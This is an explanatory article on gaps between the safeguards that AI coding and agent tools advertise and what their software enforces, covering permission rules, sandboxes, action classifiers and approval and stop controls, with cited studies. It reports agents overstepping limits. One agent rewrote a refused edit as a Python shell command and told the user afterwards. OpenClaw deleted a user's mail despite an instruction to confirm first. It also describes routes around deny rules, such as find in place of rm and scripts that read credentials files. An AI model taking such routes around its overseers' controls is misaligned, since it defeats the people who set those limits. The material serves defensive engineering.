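# When an AI agent's documented safeguards differ from what its software enforces

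## How an agent tool states a protection and how it enforces one

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and calling online services. Those actions can destroy work or leak data, so developers build in safeguards such as approval prompts, read-only modes and lists of forbidden commands. A *stated protection* is what a safeguard will prevent according to documentation, a label, a prompt or the agent itself. The *enforced protection* is what the software prevents, whatever the model attempts. Any difference between the two is an *enforcement gap*.

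The *agent harness* is the program around the model. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses for coding agents and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness sends the model the conversation and a list of tools. The model answers with text or with a *tool call*, a request that the harness perform one action with given inputs. The harness performs or refuses the action and returns the result for the next round. The model only produces text and can't delete anything unless the harness runs something for it, so a protection in the harness can hold whatever the model outputs. Harnesses vary enormously in how much protection they contain. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research tool of about 100 lines, has little beyond limits on cost and number of steps, while OpenAI's Codex combines policy rules, a reviewing model and operating-system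 limits on three platforms.

### One request, from the model to the disk

Suppose a developer types "delete the old logs" into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a project that has a `logs` folder. The request doesn't specify which logs, how old, or where, so the model decides. It might list the folder and then propose `rm logs/app-2025.log`, or it might propose `find logs -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete`, which deletes every log older than thirty days. Either way, the harness receives a call to its shell tool, Bash.

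The model may have read an *instruction file*, a plain-language file such as `CLAUDE.md`, in which the developer wrote "ask before deleting logs". That sentence can influence the model but can't block any action. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces permission rules, not the model, and instructions change what the model tries to do but not what the harness allows.

A *permission rule* is a setting that makes the harness allow an action, ask about it or deny it. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot create an exception to a broad deny rule. For shell commands, the harness checks only the command text. With `Bash(rm *)` on the deny list, it refuses `rm logs/app-2025.log`, as well as an `rm` inside `cd logs && rm app-2025.log` or inside a loop. The rule does not stop a `find` command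 or a Python script that deletes the same file. The model cannot override a matching rule, but it writes the command text that determines whether a rule matches. Anthropic therefore warns that a deny rule covers the form of the command the model usually produces and is not a security boundary around the program.

When no rule applies, the *permission mode*, a session-wide setting, determines which actions run without asking the user. Anthropic documents six modes for Claude Code. In Manual mode, both deletions wait for approval. In acceptEdits mode, the harness automatically approves file edits, as well as `rm`, `mv` and a few other file commands inside the working directory. `find` is not on that list, so the harness prompts the developer if the model deletes the log with `find` but not if it uses `rm`. The dontAsk mode refuses almost anything that would have needed a prompt. The bypassPermissions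 mode runs nearly everything, although deny rules still apply.

A prompt of this kind is an *approval gate*, a point where an action should wait for a person's decision. It can block any action that reaches it, whether or not the model cooperates, but it depends on the person paying attention. Claude Code's dialog shows a short description and the command. For the `find` version, the person sees a pattern and an age limit but no list of the files to be deleted. Many prompts also offer the answer "Yes, and don't ask again". For a shell command, that answer saves an allow rule for later sessions in the same repository, so matching commands can then run without approval.

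In auto mode, a second model called the *action classifier* reviews the agent's proposed actions in place of the user. Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts interactive terminal sessions in this mode unless a flag or setting selects another. Most reads and edits inside the project skip the review, but shell deletions normally go through it. When Claude Code itself sends the request, the classifier receives the user's messages, the text of `CLAUDE.md` and the tool calls other than read-only lookups. The harness removes the agent's prose and tool results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that otherwise the agent, or hostile text in a file, could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

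In the log example, that choice means the classifier cannot check that the file is old. It receives "delete the old logs" and the `rm` command, but not the folder listing with the dates. Its default instructions also support both allowing and blocking the command, since they permit local file operations in the working directory but forbid irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. In a similar case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent issued a command to delete remote branches. Anthropic counts that as an action to block, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

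Beneath all this there may be a *sandbox*, a set of limits that the operating system puts on the files and network a process can reach. The sandbox has no access to the request or to anyone's intentions. It acts when a running process tries to open, write or delete a particular path, so the same limits apply to `rm`, `find`, a Python script and any programs they start. It may still not protect the old logs. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands can write to the working directory by default, so they can delete the project's logs but not logs elsewhere, such as those in `/var/log`.

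Claude Code's sandbox is also off until someone turns it on, and if it cannot start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Engineers call this *fail-open* because the action proceeds when its check cannot run. Auto mode is *fail-closed* because Claude Code blocks an action when the review server returns no decision. Turning the sandbox on also means that, by default, Claude Code stops prompting for most commands that run inside it, even in Manual mode, so a developer who turned it on for safety would no longer be prompted before `rm logs/app-2025.log` runs.

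Codex relies more on its sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox mode, which sets what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which sets when it must stop and ask. Under the default preset for a version-controlled folder, the agent edits files and runs commands in the workspace without asking, so it would normally delete the old logs without a prompt. Codex also offers a reviewing model, but it judges only actions that already need approval, mainly those that would cross the sandbox boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the proportions with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox without review and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. Both companies can truthfully advertise a model that reviews risky actions, but this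 deletion would normally go to Claude Code's reviewer and not to Codex's.

If the logs are in an online service, the model may reach them through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard for connecting a model to tools offered by a server. The tool call might be `purge_logs` with a date. Shell rules do not match this call, and Claude Code's sandbox does not contain it, because local MCP servers run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. The harness can still allow the tool by name, deny it, or ask the user first, but it cannot observe what the server does after the call.

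### Advice and enforcement

An instruction file, a sentence in the chat and the model's own training are advice. They change what the model attempts, and they fail when the model misreads or drops them. Trębacz and colleagues distinguish such advice from enforcement in a footnote about Codex's full-access mode, where the environment enforces no rules although OpenAI has trained the model to obey policy. The harness enforces protections through permission rules, modes, gates and classifiers, which act before a tool call runs, on whatever information the harness passes to them. The operating system enforces a sandbox while the process runs.

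An agent tool can use the same label for a protection whether the software enforces it or only instructs the model to follow it. Claude Code's plan mode is for research and proposals, and in most sessions the harness blocks file edits until the user approves a plan. According to Anthropic, in an interactive terminal session where the user has made bypassPermissions available, the model is still told to plan without editing, but any edit it attempts runs without a prompt. The status bar shows "plan mode on" in both cases. The auto-mode classifier treats a boundary typed into the chat, such as "don't push", as a reason to block an action, but it rereads the boundary from the transcript at each check, so the boundary can be lost when the harness shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee.

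Many products have no operating-system layer. In the survey by Barbaste and colleagues, five of the eleven harnesses ship without a sandbox of their own, and a sixth, Hermes, leaves isolation to whichever environment the user runs it in. The developers of Pi, one of the five, defend the omission by arguing that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary." OpenCode's source code uses the word "sandbox" to mean a separate working copy of the repository.

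### Where users meet a stated protection

The most exact description of a protection is usually in the documentation, but few people read that before each session. Most of what a user believes about a safeguard comes from shorter texts.

A line in a settings file can state a protection that the tool doesn't enforce. Someone who writes `Grep(docs/**)` in Claude Code's deny list would reasonably expect it to stop the agent from searching `docs`. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness accepts the line but never matches a search against it, and the rule that works is `Read(docs/**)`. Names can also mislead. The transcript labels a tool "Stop Task", but a rule has to use the name `TaskStop`. Manual mode still has the configuration value `default`, although new terminal sessions now start in auto mode.

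Mode labels in the status bar reduce a page of conditions to two or three words, and "accept edits on" does not mention deletion. Approval dialogs are narrower. Claude Code titles some of them "Bash command (unsandboxed)", which gives the user accurate and useful information about that one command. With MCP, part of the text comes from outside the harness, because the server's developer wrote the tool's name, its description and any annotation marking it as read-only or destructive. The agent's own statements are the least dependable, because the harness does not turn a promise such as "I'll check with you before I delete anything" into a rule.

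### Forms of the enforcement gap

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) uses "enforcement gap" for the difference between stated and enforced protection in controls that pause or cancel an agent's run, but the same difference also occurs in rules, modes and labels.

In the simplest mismatch, nothing enforces the stated protection. For example, a settings page might have a box marked "Protect log files" whose value the harness stores but no code reads. A real example is the `.claudeignore` file, whose name suggests that it hides files from the agent but which has no effect. Written rules are a larger source of mismatches. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) counts how many security rules in 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files lack a matching built-in control, and observes that neither the file nor the application shows whether anything will enforce a given sentence.

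A safeguard has partial coverage when it blocks some ways of causing an effect but not others. For example, a hypothetical read-only mode might disable the file editor but leave the shell available, so `rm` could still delete files. The deny rule that blocks `rm` but not `find` is another example. UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* warn of the same problem when a script runs `rm -rf`.

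A check can also run at the wrong time. For example, while a developer reads a dialog asking whether to delete `logs/`, a second tool call from the same step may already be emptying `archive/`. *Stop Means Stop* measured this behaviour in every framework it evaluated that has a gate before execution and can run steps in parallel. *Airlock* (2026) lists CrewAI as a framework whose guardrails and human review run after execution. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) records a case in which a late click on "Allow" runs a step after the user has pressed Stop.

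Sometimes a harness depends on another component to enforce a protection. Suppose a harness is documented as confirming every destructive call, but it relies on each server to mark its destructive tools. If the author of a log server forgets to mark `purge_logs`, no confirmation dialog appears. Codex has this dependency. OpenAI states that destructive MCP calls always require approval *when the tool advertises a destructive annotation*. That statement is accurate, but a user who remembers only the first half will wrongly believe that unmarked destructive tools always require approval too.

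Other protections hold only in a particular mode or version. For example, a team's guide may state that the agent asks before deleting, which was true in the mode its author used but is false for a colleague who switched to a faster one. Plan mode is the documented example, and human-factors researchers call this kind of mistake mode confusion. In Claude Code, a deny rule on reading a path also stops the Write tool from changing it, but only from version 2.1.228 onward.

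The remaining form is a protection that works at some rate but is described without one. For example, a product page might read "blocks dangerous deletions" when the classifier behind it stops nine in ten. Anthropic reported that its classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, or about nine actions, so the estimate is rough. In a newer test, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier blocked 89% of 1,053 planted dangerous commands. Trębacz and colleagues report 90.3% for Codex's reviewer on synthetic cases and do not expect such systems to offer deterministic guarantees. The three figures come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the products or to show that one has improved. Approval gates also work at some rate. Paid testers who saw the same 1,053 commands in a permission prompt stopped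 13.6% of them.

### Gaps, bugs and attacks

A bug is code that does something its developers did not intend. An enforcement gap may come from a bug, but it can also arise when the code works as designed and the description is wrong, out of date or too short. The description may even understate the protection. UT Austin's slides say that a deny rule on reading `~/.ssh` cannot stop the agent from running `cat` on a key in the shell, while Anthropic's documentation says such rules do apply to `cat` and other file commands the harness recognises. The slides may describe an older version, or one of the two texts may be mistaken, so a student who trusts the slides may be underrating the safeguard. Running `cat` on a harmless file under such a rule would settle the question for a given installation.

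A gap can also cause harm without an attacker. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, someone has planted instructions in material it reads, or the model pursues a goal of its own. Only the planted instructions involve an outsider. In the log example, the developer who asked for a tidy folder loses the files when the harness refuses `rm` and the model, still trying to finish the job, writes `find` instead. Trębacz and colleagues expect any agent optimised to complete tasks to push against approval boundaries in this way, because it would treat them as obstacles. An attacker could use the same gap.

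## Rules in instruction files and settings

A developer can write "never run npm publish" in `CLAUDE.md` to keep an agent from releasing a package, and "never put customer secrets in logs" to protect customer data. The model receives both as advice. Only the first can also become a deny rule, because the harness can compare the text of a command with `Bash(npm publish *)` before running it. Applying the second requires judging whether a string is a customer's secret and whether the file receiving it is a log. Claude Code's permission rules and sandbox check tool names, command text, file paths and web domains, but not what a command writes. The secrets rule therefore depends on the model's judgement unless the developer adds a scanner or a *hook*, a script that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as just before a tool call.

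Both examples come from *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Ting Yan's August 2026 study of how many written security rules have a built-in control that could enforce them.

### Counting the rules a control could enforce

Yan searched GitHub for files named `CLAUDE.md`, examined 647 repositories and kept 481 after removing forks, very short files and files not mainly in English. A program split each file into lines and sentences and kept those containing rule words such as "must", "never", "only" or "do not", which left 4,661 segments. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then classified a segment as a security rule if an agent that disregarded it could harm security or privacy. For each security rule, the model also assessed whether Claude Code's documented controls could enforce it with no added code. It classified 870 segments as security rules and 144 of those, or 16.6%, as enforceable in this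 way.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a match. Yan required a control to cover the whole rule: the action, its target, the condition that makes the action wrong, and the person who must approve it. A control did not count if it worked only by also blocking many safe actions. "Do not run rails credentials" passes because a deny rule can block exactly that command. "Run npm publish only when cutting a release" fails, even though the command is just as easy to match, because no permission rule can check whether a release is under way.

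To check the model, two security practitioners labelled 180 segments without seeing its answers or each other's. The segments included 60 from each of the model's three groups (not about security, security without a match, security with a match), and Yan weighted the results by the real size of each group. After the annotators' disagreements were settled, the estimate was 4.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 6.7%. One annotator also applied a looser standard, accepting any control that could at least target the command, path or domain in the rule, which gave an estimate of 14.3%. The study's headline range of about 4 to 16% is based on these results.

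The annotators agreed on 111 of the 115 segments that both considered security rules, so the range comes mostly from the choice of standard. The language model found every match the annotators accepted, but they confirmed only about 35% of the matches it reported, usually because it counted a match whenever a rule mentioned something that could be blocked. The strict figure is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a rule will be enforced as written, but it leaves out partial protection that may still be worth having. For example, a developer who mostly fears an accidental release might be satisfied with an approval prompt on every `npm publish`.

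One annotator read 50 complete files and found 95 security rules, but the extraction program had retrieved only 63 of them (66.3%, interval 48.8 to 82.0%). The missed rules included flat statements, rules broken across headings and rules without any of the chosen words, and they may have matching controls at a different rate from the retrieved rules. On a second collection of 701 files, the language model's labels gave a 25.1% match rate, but no person checked them. Most of the main sample is recent and obscure, and 58% of the repositories with security rules have no stars on GitHub, so the rates may not apply to large, established projects.

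Yan did not measure whether anyone had switched on a matching control, configured it correctly or found that it worked. A "never run npm publish" rule in `CLAUDE.md` counts as matched even if the repository's settings contain no deny rule. The share of these rules that built-in controls enforce in practice could therefore be lower than 4.4%. Teams may also enforce some of the unmatched rules elsewhere, through hooks or automated checks on the code they submit.

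### A channel that returns no feedback

Yan calls `CLAUDE.md` a write-only channel because a developer who writes a security rule there gets no feedback, whether or not a control could enforce it. In ordinary code, a programmer usually learns of a mistake because the compiler rejects it, a test fails or a log shows what ran. A rule's wording doesn't reliably show whether it has a matching control either. By the language model's count, 23% of rules starting with "never" had a matching control, compared with 19% of those with "do not" and 7% of those with "must", but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

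To find out whether the software enforces a rule, the developer has to read the documentation for permissions and sandboxing, which even careful readers can misread. Yan's reference table of Claude Code's controls listed the setting `additionalDirectories` as restricting which folders a tool may touch, but it actually grants access to extra folders. A later audit found that the error had not changed any labels.

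According to Anthropic, Claude Code's `/context all` command lists the instruction files loaded at launch, and `/doctor prompt-audit` looks for outdated or contradictory instructions. One of Yan's proposed remedies is to mark individual rules as enforced or advisory, which neither command does.

Anthropic's documentation calls the contents of `CLAUDE.md` "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends fewer than 200 lines, because the model follows longer files less reliably. The harness loads a `CLAUDE.md` in a subfolder only once the model works with a file there. If that `CLAUDE.md` is over a size limit, the model receives only its beginning and an instruction to read the rest, so it won't see a prohibition at the bottom until it does.

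### The inbox deletion

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent that can manage inboxes and calendars. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it rapidly deleted her mail as she watched (Ahmed, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, Fortune, 2026). She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

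The technologist Willison quotes her instruction on his weblog. She asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens a long conversation to fit within the model's limits, and by her account the instruction was lost in the process.

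Yue called it a "rookie mistake", but that explanation may be incomplete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in the agent's instruction files and did not know whether she had missed one. Either way, she was relying on text for the model to follow as her safeguard.

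A harness can enforce a request like hers. Yan counts "commit and push only when asked" as a rule with a match, because an ask rule on the git command covers it. An ask rule on a tool that deletes mail would work the same way in any harness that supports one. It would also survive compaction, which shortens the conversation but doesn't change the settings.

In Claude Code, compaction can remove an instruction that the user gave only in the chat. According to Anthropic, the harness then rereads the project's main `CLAUDE.md` from disk and passes it back to the model. An instruction copied into that file therefore lasts longer, though the model can still disobey it.

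### One credentials file, several ways to read it

Unlike rules in an instruction file, rules in a settings file are ones the software enforces, and it gives a little more feedback about them. For example, Claude Code warns at startup about a deny rule that names a tool it doesn't recognise. This warning catches misspelled tool names, but not a valid rule that covers less than its author intended.

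Suppose a developer keeps cloud access keys in `~/.aws/credentials` and adds `Read(~/.aws/credentials)` to Claude Code's deny list. Whether the agent can still read the file depends on how it tries, even though the rule appears to block all access.

If the model calls the built-in Read tool, the harness compares the path with the rule and refuses the call if they match. It also refuses Edit and Write calls on that path. For the search tools Grep and Glob, Anthropic promises only a "best-effort attempt". In the shell, the harness recognises common file commands such as `cat` and `head`, so it also refuses `cat ~/.aws/credentials`.

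Anthropic's documentation says the deny rule doesn't cover a Python script that opens the credentials file, or a recursive text search started in the folder that holds it. In both cases, the command the harness receives might not mention the file, which leaves the harness with no path to compare with the rule.

The operating system can stop the script only if the developer has turned on the sandbox. Claude Code then combines the path rules from its permission settings with the sandbox's own, so the developer's `Read` rule applies to every sandboxed process. The same rule therefore gives much stronger protection on a machine with a working sandbox than on one without.

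| How the agent reaches the file | What governs the attempt | Does the `Read` deny rule stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in Read, Edit or Write tool | The harness | Yes |
| Built-in Grep or Glob search | The harness | Best effort |
| Recognised shell command that names the file | The harness, and the operating system if the sandbox is on | Yes |
| Script or recursive search that doesn't name the file | The operating system, if the sandbox is on | Only with the sandbox on |
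| Tool on a local MCP server | Permission rules for that tool | No |

The combination works in one direction only. If the developer puts the path in the sandbox's `denyRead` list instead, the operating system stops `cat` and the Python script, but the built-in Read tool runs outside the sandbox, so the entry doesn't affect it. According to Anthropic, `sandbox.credentials`, a setting made for protecting secrets, also affects only sandboxed shell commands. Without any such entries, sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole computer, including credentials. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide for its staff and students, says the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

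An earlier approval can let a script read the file even with the deny rule and the sandbox in place. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may ask to run it again outside. Manual mode normally prompts the user for approval first. But if the developer once allowed all commands beginning with `python`, that rule also approves the second attempt, and the script reads the file without a prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents retries outside the sandbox.

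A developer can put a single boundary around all of these routes by running Claude Code entirely inside a container or virtual machine, which confines the file tools, MCP servers and hooks too. Anthropic considers the built-in sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended work. The agent can still access any files the developer places inside the container, so credentials have to stay out of it.

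Rules that forbid particular commands are even weaker than rules about paths. Yan cites a 2026 review in which Rashidi rates the command denylists shipped with such tools as 69.0 to 98.6% fragile. Testers can look for this weakness with differential testing, which compares how a checker and the shell interpret the same input.

### How the documentation words these limits

Anthropic made its description of these limits more precise during 2026. The May version of *Configure permissions* warned that deny rules don't apply to a script that opens files itself, but further down it said that deny rules "block Claude from even attempting to access restricted resources." A reader who found only the second passage would have wrongly believed that a deny rule fully protected the credentials file. By late November, Anthropic had removed the quoted sentence and added the case of the recursive search.

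The May page also included `Bash(git * main)` in a sample list of commands to allow without asking. Claude Code now warns about this rule at startup, because the asterisk can stand for any git subcommand and for options that make git start another program. Anyone who copied the sample gave Claude Code much wider permission than the rule appeared to give.

Developers can also misread path notation. Anthropic explains that when a path in a permission rule has one leading slash, its starting point depends on which settings file holds the rule. `Read(/secrets/**)` in a user's personal settings therefore protects `~/.claude/secrets`, not a `secrets` folder in the project. An absolute path needs two leading slashes in a permission rule but only the usual one in the sandbox settings. A developer who copies a path between the two can end up protecting a folder that doesn't exist.

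The software changes as well as the text. Freitag, a developer and security practitioner, tested Claude Code in August 2025 with a deny rule on reading `.env`, a file that often holds passwords and keys. The rule blocked the Read tool, but a file-comparison command printed the contents without a permission prompt. When he repeated the test in October on a newer version, Claude Code prompted him before running the command. Someone relying on the August result could easily underestimate the tool's safeguards by October.

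Guides written by other organisations can also introduce errors. The University of Vermont says that a sandbox entry allowing a read always overrides one denying it, while Anthropic says that the entry with the narrower path takes precedence. If a developer allows reads across the home folder but denies the credentials file, that file is readable under Vermont's account but blocked under Anthropic's. Vermont also describes a deny rule set by an administrator as absolute, which is close to how Anthropic describes managed settings. A deny rule on a private machine is less secure, because a *mod* (an add-on the user has installed) can approve a call that the rule blocks if the machine has no managed settings and the user isn't signed in through a Team or Enterprise plan.

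Codex has a comparable problem with reading. OpenAI describes its sandbox as limiting what the agent "can touch", typically to the current workspace, and many people would take "touch" to include reading. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* says that the Codex documentation presents file reading as configurable, but that Duke staff had found as of April 2026 that Codex could read almost anything on the computer regardless of the configuration. Duke does not describe its tests, and OpenAI may have changed the behaviour since, so the finding is only a reason to check a current installation.

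### A rule that guarded the wrong repository

An enforced rule can also protect the wrong thing. *Claude Code deny rules* (Bell Main, 2026) describes a security training project with two repositories, one for code and one for teaching material, each containing a folder named `content`. The team had put `Edit(./content/**)` in the code repository's settings to stop the agent from editing that repository's `content` folder.

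In a permission rule, `./` means the current directory, so the rule applies to a different folder when the session moves. Bell Main's session started in the code repository and then moved to the teaching repository. The harness then blocked edits to the teaching material, which the agent was supposed to change, and allowed edits to the folder the team had meant to protect.

The agent reported the refusal and made the same changes through Python in the shell, which the rule didn't cover. Later it did so again, told Bell Main, and said it should have asked first. The teaching material contains fake passwords and deliberately insecure code, so she wrongly assumed that a content-safety check was causing the refusals and told the agent to loosen the rule. The cause became clear only when the agent traced the refusal to the code repository's settings.

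She noticed the mistake because the rule blocked work that she wanted done. A second rule, meant to stop the agent from reading the code repository's `.env` file, also began with `./`, so that file lost its protection whenever the session moved. This kind of mistake is harder to notice because no error message appears when a harness permits something it should have refused.

A review of the fix found more gaps in the project's safeguards. An action could go ahead even when the hook meant to check it failed, because Claude Code by default continues after most hook errors, and these hooks reported success when a helper program was missing. The settings file and hook scripts were not protected against edits by the agent. Claude Code's sandbox would have helped a little, since it stops shell commands from writing to the settings files and the standard hooks folder.

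Deleting one dot would apparently fix the rule by anchoring it to the session's primary working directory. Bell Main didn't make the change straight away, because that directory depends on where a session starts, and the problem had begun with a session that started in one repository and worked in another. She made the change conditional on a test in which a fresh session tries both an edit and a shell write to the protected folder, from the repository's root, from a subfolder and from the other repository.

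## Approval, stop and timeout controls

A harness applies a permission rule at the moment it checks a tool call, but an approval prompt, stop button or timeout has to hold for seconds or hours while other parts of the agent may still be running. In *Stop Means Stop* (July 2026), Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher in London, tested whether these controls hold in six open-source *agent frameworks*, the libraries developers use to build agents. His main tests used no language model, because he wanted to know what a framework does with a given set of actions, regardless of their source.

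### What an operator expects

Khan wrote the operator's expectations as four clauses:

1. While a run waits for a decision, none of its actions that need approval takes effect.
2. An action that the operator rejects never takes effect.
3. Resuming a run does not repeat an action.
4. Once the framework has reported a cancellation or timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

An action takes effect when the tool can no longer undo it, for example when it submits an email for delivery. A tool that only continues calculating during a pause does not violate any of the clauses.

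No framework publishes these clauses as a specification. Khan derived one for each control that the frameworks ship (approval, rejection, resumption, and cancellation or timeout) from what an operator would assume based on the control's name and documentation. His main example is LangGraph, LangChain's framework in which a developer lays out an agent's work as a graph of connected functions. LangChain describes its `interrupt` function as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input." The graph is the whole workflow, so a reader could easily conclude that the whole workflow stops. The company's announcement, *Making it easier to build human-in-the-loop agents with interrupt*, also describes pausing "execution of the graph half way through."

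Some users read it that way too. In a LangChain forum thread, *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, someone replied that there is "no partial interrupt() inside one run." Khan also cites a practitioner's guide that describes the pause as preventing an action until someone decides, and an issue in which a LangGraph maintainer tracks the lack of a barrier across simultaneous pauses. He found no framework documentation warning that parallel actions continue while one branch waits for approval.

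### A refund that the rejection cannot stop

LangGraph runs its functions, called nodes, in rounds, and all the nodes ready in a round run in parallel. Suppose a shop's support agent reaches a round with two nodes. One pauses to ask a supervisor whether to settle a complaint, and the other sends the customer £200. The developer put both in the same round, assuming that the pause would stop both. The times below are invented, but the order of events matches what Khan observed.

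| Time | Approval branch | Refund branch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Starts | Starts |
| 5 ms | Calls `interrupt` and waits | Still running |
| 60 ms | Waiting | The payment service accepts the refund |
| 70 ms | The framework ends the round and passes on the question | Finished |
| 40 s | The supervisor clicks "Reject" | The money has already gone |

In Khan's tests, the parallel action finished in the same round that raised the pause, before the framework returned control to any program that could deliver a decision, so a faster supervisor would not help. When he repeated the test with a real web request to a local server, the request arrived 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

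To find out which actions still run during an approval pause, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows. Each was a tree of three to eight nodes, with one approval gate and one to three actions that had an effect. Actions in the same round as the gate ran during the pause in 577 of 577 cases. Parallel actions due in a later round ran in 0 of 331 cases, and actions downstream of the gate in 0 of 363. LangGraph therefore starts no new rounds during the pause and holds back whatever comes after the gate on the same branch, but it doesn't stop the rest of the current round.

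The developer in the example could protect the refund by moving it behind the approval node. He could also call `interrupt` inside the refund tool before it contacts the payment service, a pattern that LangChain documents. Either change would protect only the refund, and any other action in that round would still run. Khan tested random workflows only on LangGraph and relied on small hand-written tests of the same arrangement for the other frameworks.

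### Actions that repeat when a run resumes

When the supervisor answers, LangGraph restarts the interrupted node from its first line. If that node charges a card and then asks whether to ship the order, it charges the card again after the supervisor answers "yes". Khan reproduced this in LangGraph and in its JavaScript version, LangGraph.js.

LangChain documents this behaviour for both languages and advises developers to make anything before the pause safe to repeat, or to put it in a separate node. Khan's results from random workflows are consistent with the advice to use a separate node. The node containing the gate ran again on every resume, but each completed action in another node ran exactly once.

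People are still surprised that code before an `interrupt()` call runs again when the agent resumes. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a 2026 post on LangChain's forum, Anthony described duplicate log lines and repeated work that the team had meant to run once for a person to check. Someone replied that the restart was intentional ("it's the contract") and recommended splitting the node in two.

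Three frameworks in the study did not repeat completed work. Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK save the results of completed work with the paused run, while LlamaIndex Workflows restores a record of which steps have finished. However, *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026), a follow-up from August, points out that according to the LlamaIndex documentation, a step that waits for an event partway through will replay from its start. Work before the wait can therefore run twice.

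The follow-up also tested crashes. CrewAI's documentation says that restoring a saved run continues it "without re-running completed work," but CrewAI 1.15.2 ran completed methods again and repeated their external effects. LangGraph lets a developer mark work as a task so that a resumed run can reuse its saved result. Version 1.2.9 kept those results across an approval pause, but when Khan killed the process and restarted it, the framework repeated work it had already recorded.

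A single approval can also make an action run several times. When several processes answered one pending approval at the same moment, the approved action usually ran once for each process, although a second answer that arrived after the first correctly had no effect. With two processes on separate machines answering at the same moment, the action ran twice in all ten trials. A company that runs its agent on several servers could therefore pay a refund twice after one approval if two servers pick up the same answer.

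No framework can prevent every repeated action by itself. UT Austin's slides on coordinating web services give the example of an agent that opens a pull request (a proposed code change) on GitHub. If the program crashes after GitHub creates the pull request but before the program records it, the program may create another when it restarts. The slides recommend giving each action a stable identity and looking it up in the outside service before acting again.

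### Actions that land after a cancellation or timeout

In Python, a framework can cancel a tool written as *asynchronous* code because the tool hands back control whenever it waits. A tool that blocks while it waits usually runs on a separate thread, which Python has no safe way to stop from outside. The framework can then report the run as cancelled while the thread still sends a refund a second later. Khan observed this in all five Python frameworks. Asynchronous tools stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where he tested them.

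LangGraph.js did worse. Even an asynchronous tool finished its action after the framework had acknowledged the cancellation, because JavaScript cannot interrupt a *promise*, its basic unit of asynchronous work. Whether "Cancel" prevents an action can therefore depend on the tool's code and programming language, which the person pressing the button does not see.

The frameworks differ more on timeouts. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run in the versions Khan tested, so he set a deadline in the surrounding program, and the action still took effect after the deadline. LlamaIndex Workflows passed the timeout test. The OpenAI Agents SDK stopped asynchronous tools in time and rejected timeouts on synchronous ones. That rejection is useful because developers learn of the limit while writing the program rather than after a late payment.

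CrewAI technically satisfies the fourth clause because no work takes effect after it reports a timeout. This does little for the operator, however, because CrewAI reports the timeout only after the late work has finished and taken effect. The deadline doesn't prevent that work, and the calling program has to wait past the deadline.

Stopping is hard to get right in finished harnesses too. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* proposes the rule that no new tool call or model request may start after a stop. Its author's harness, Crewroom, passed an automated test of that rule but failed the broader checklist item on stopping. A harness fails that item if it fails any tested part.

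In a system with several agents, stopping the one at fault may be too late if another agent has already read its output. *Airlock* describes a smart-home test in which a planning agent issued a faulty schedule and an assistant had been using it for 15 seconds before an alert. Blocking the planner's output at that point still let through 13 wrong lamp commands per run, as many as doing nothing, because the assistant kept acting on the schedule it had already read.

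### Results by framework

The table gives the results of *Stop Means Stop* for the exact versions Khan tested. "Yes" means that the unwanted effect occurred.

| Framework and version | Parallel action ran during an approval pause | Action repeated on resume | Action landed after cancellation | Action landed after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes on a thread, no if asynchronous | Yes, with an outside deadline |
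| LlamaIndex Workflows (core 0.14.23) | Yes | No | Yes on a thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes on a thread, no if asynchronous | Yes, with an outside deadline |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes on a thread, no if asynchronous | No if asynchronous; refuses timeouts on synchronous tools |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No gate before execution | Not tested | Yes on a thread | No, but it lands before a late timeout report |
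| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, even if asynchronous | Yes |

A framework that let the parallel action run during the pause also broke the second clause, because the operator could no longer prevent that action by rejecting it. Khan therefore treats the late rejection as a consequence of the leak, not a separate fault.

CrewAI's human review comes after execution, so it cannot prevent an action, however well it works. Khan leaves CrewAI out of that count because it has no approval pause for a parallel action to bypass.

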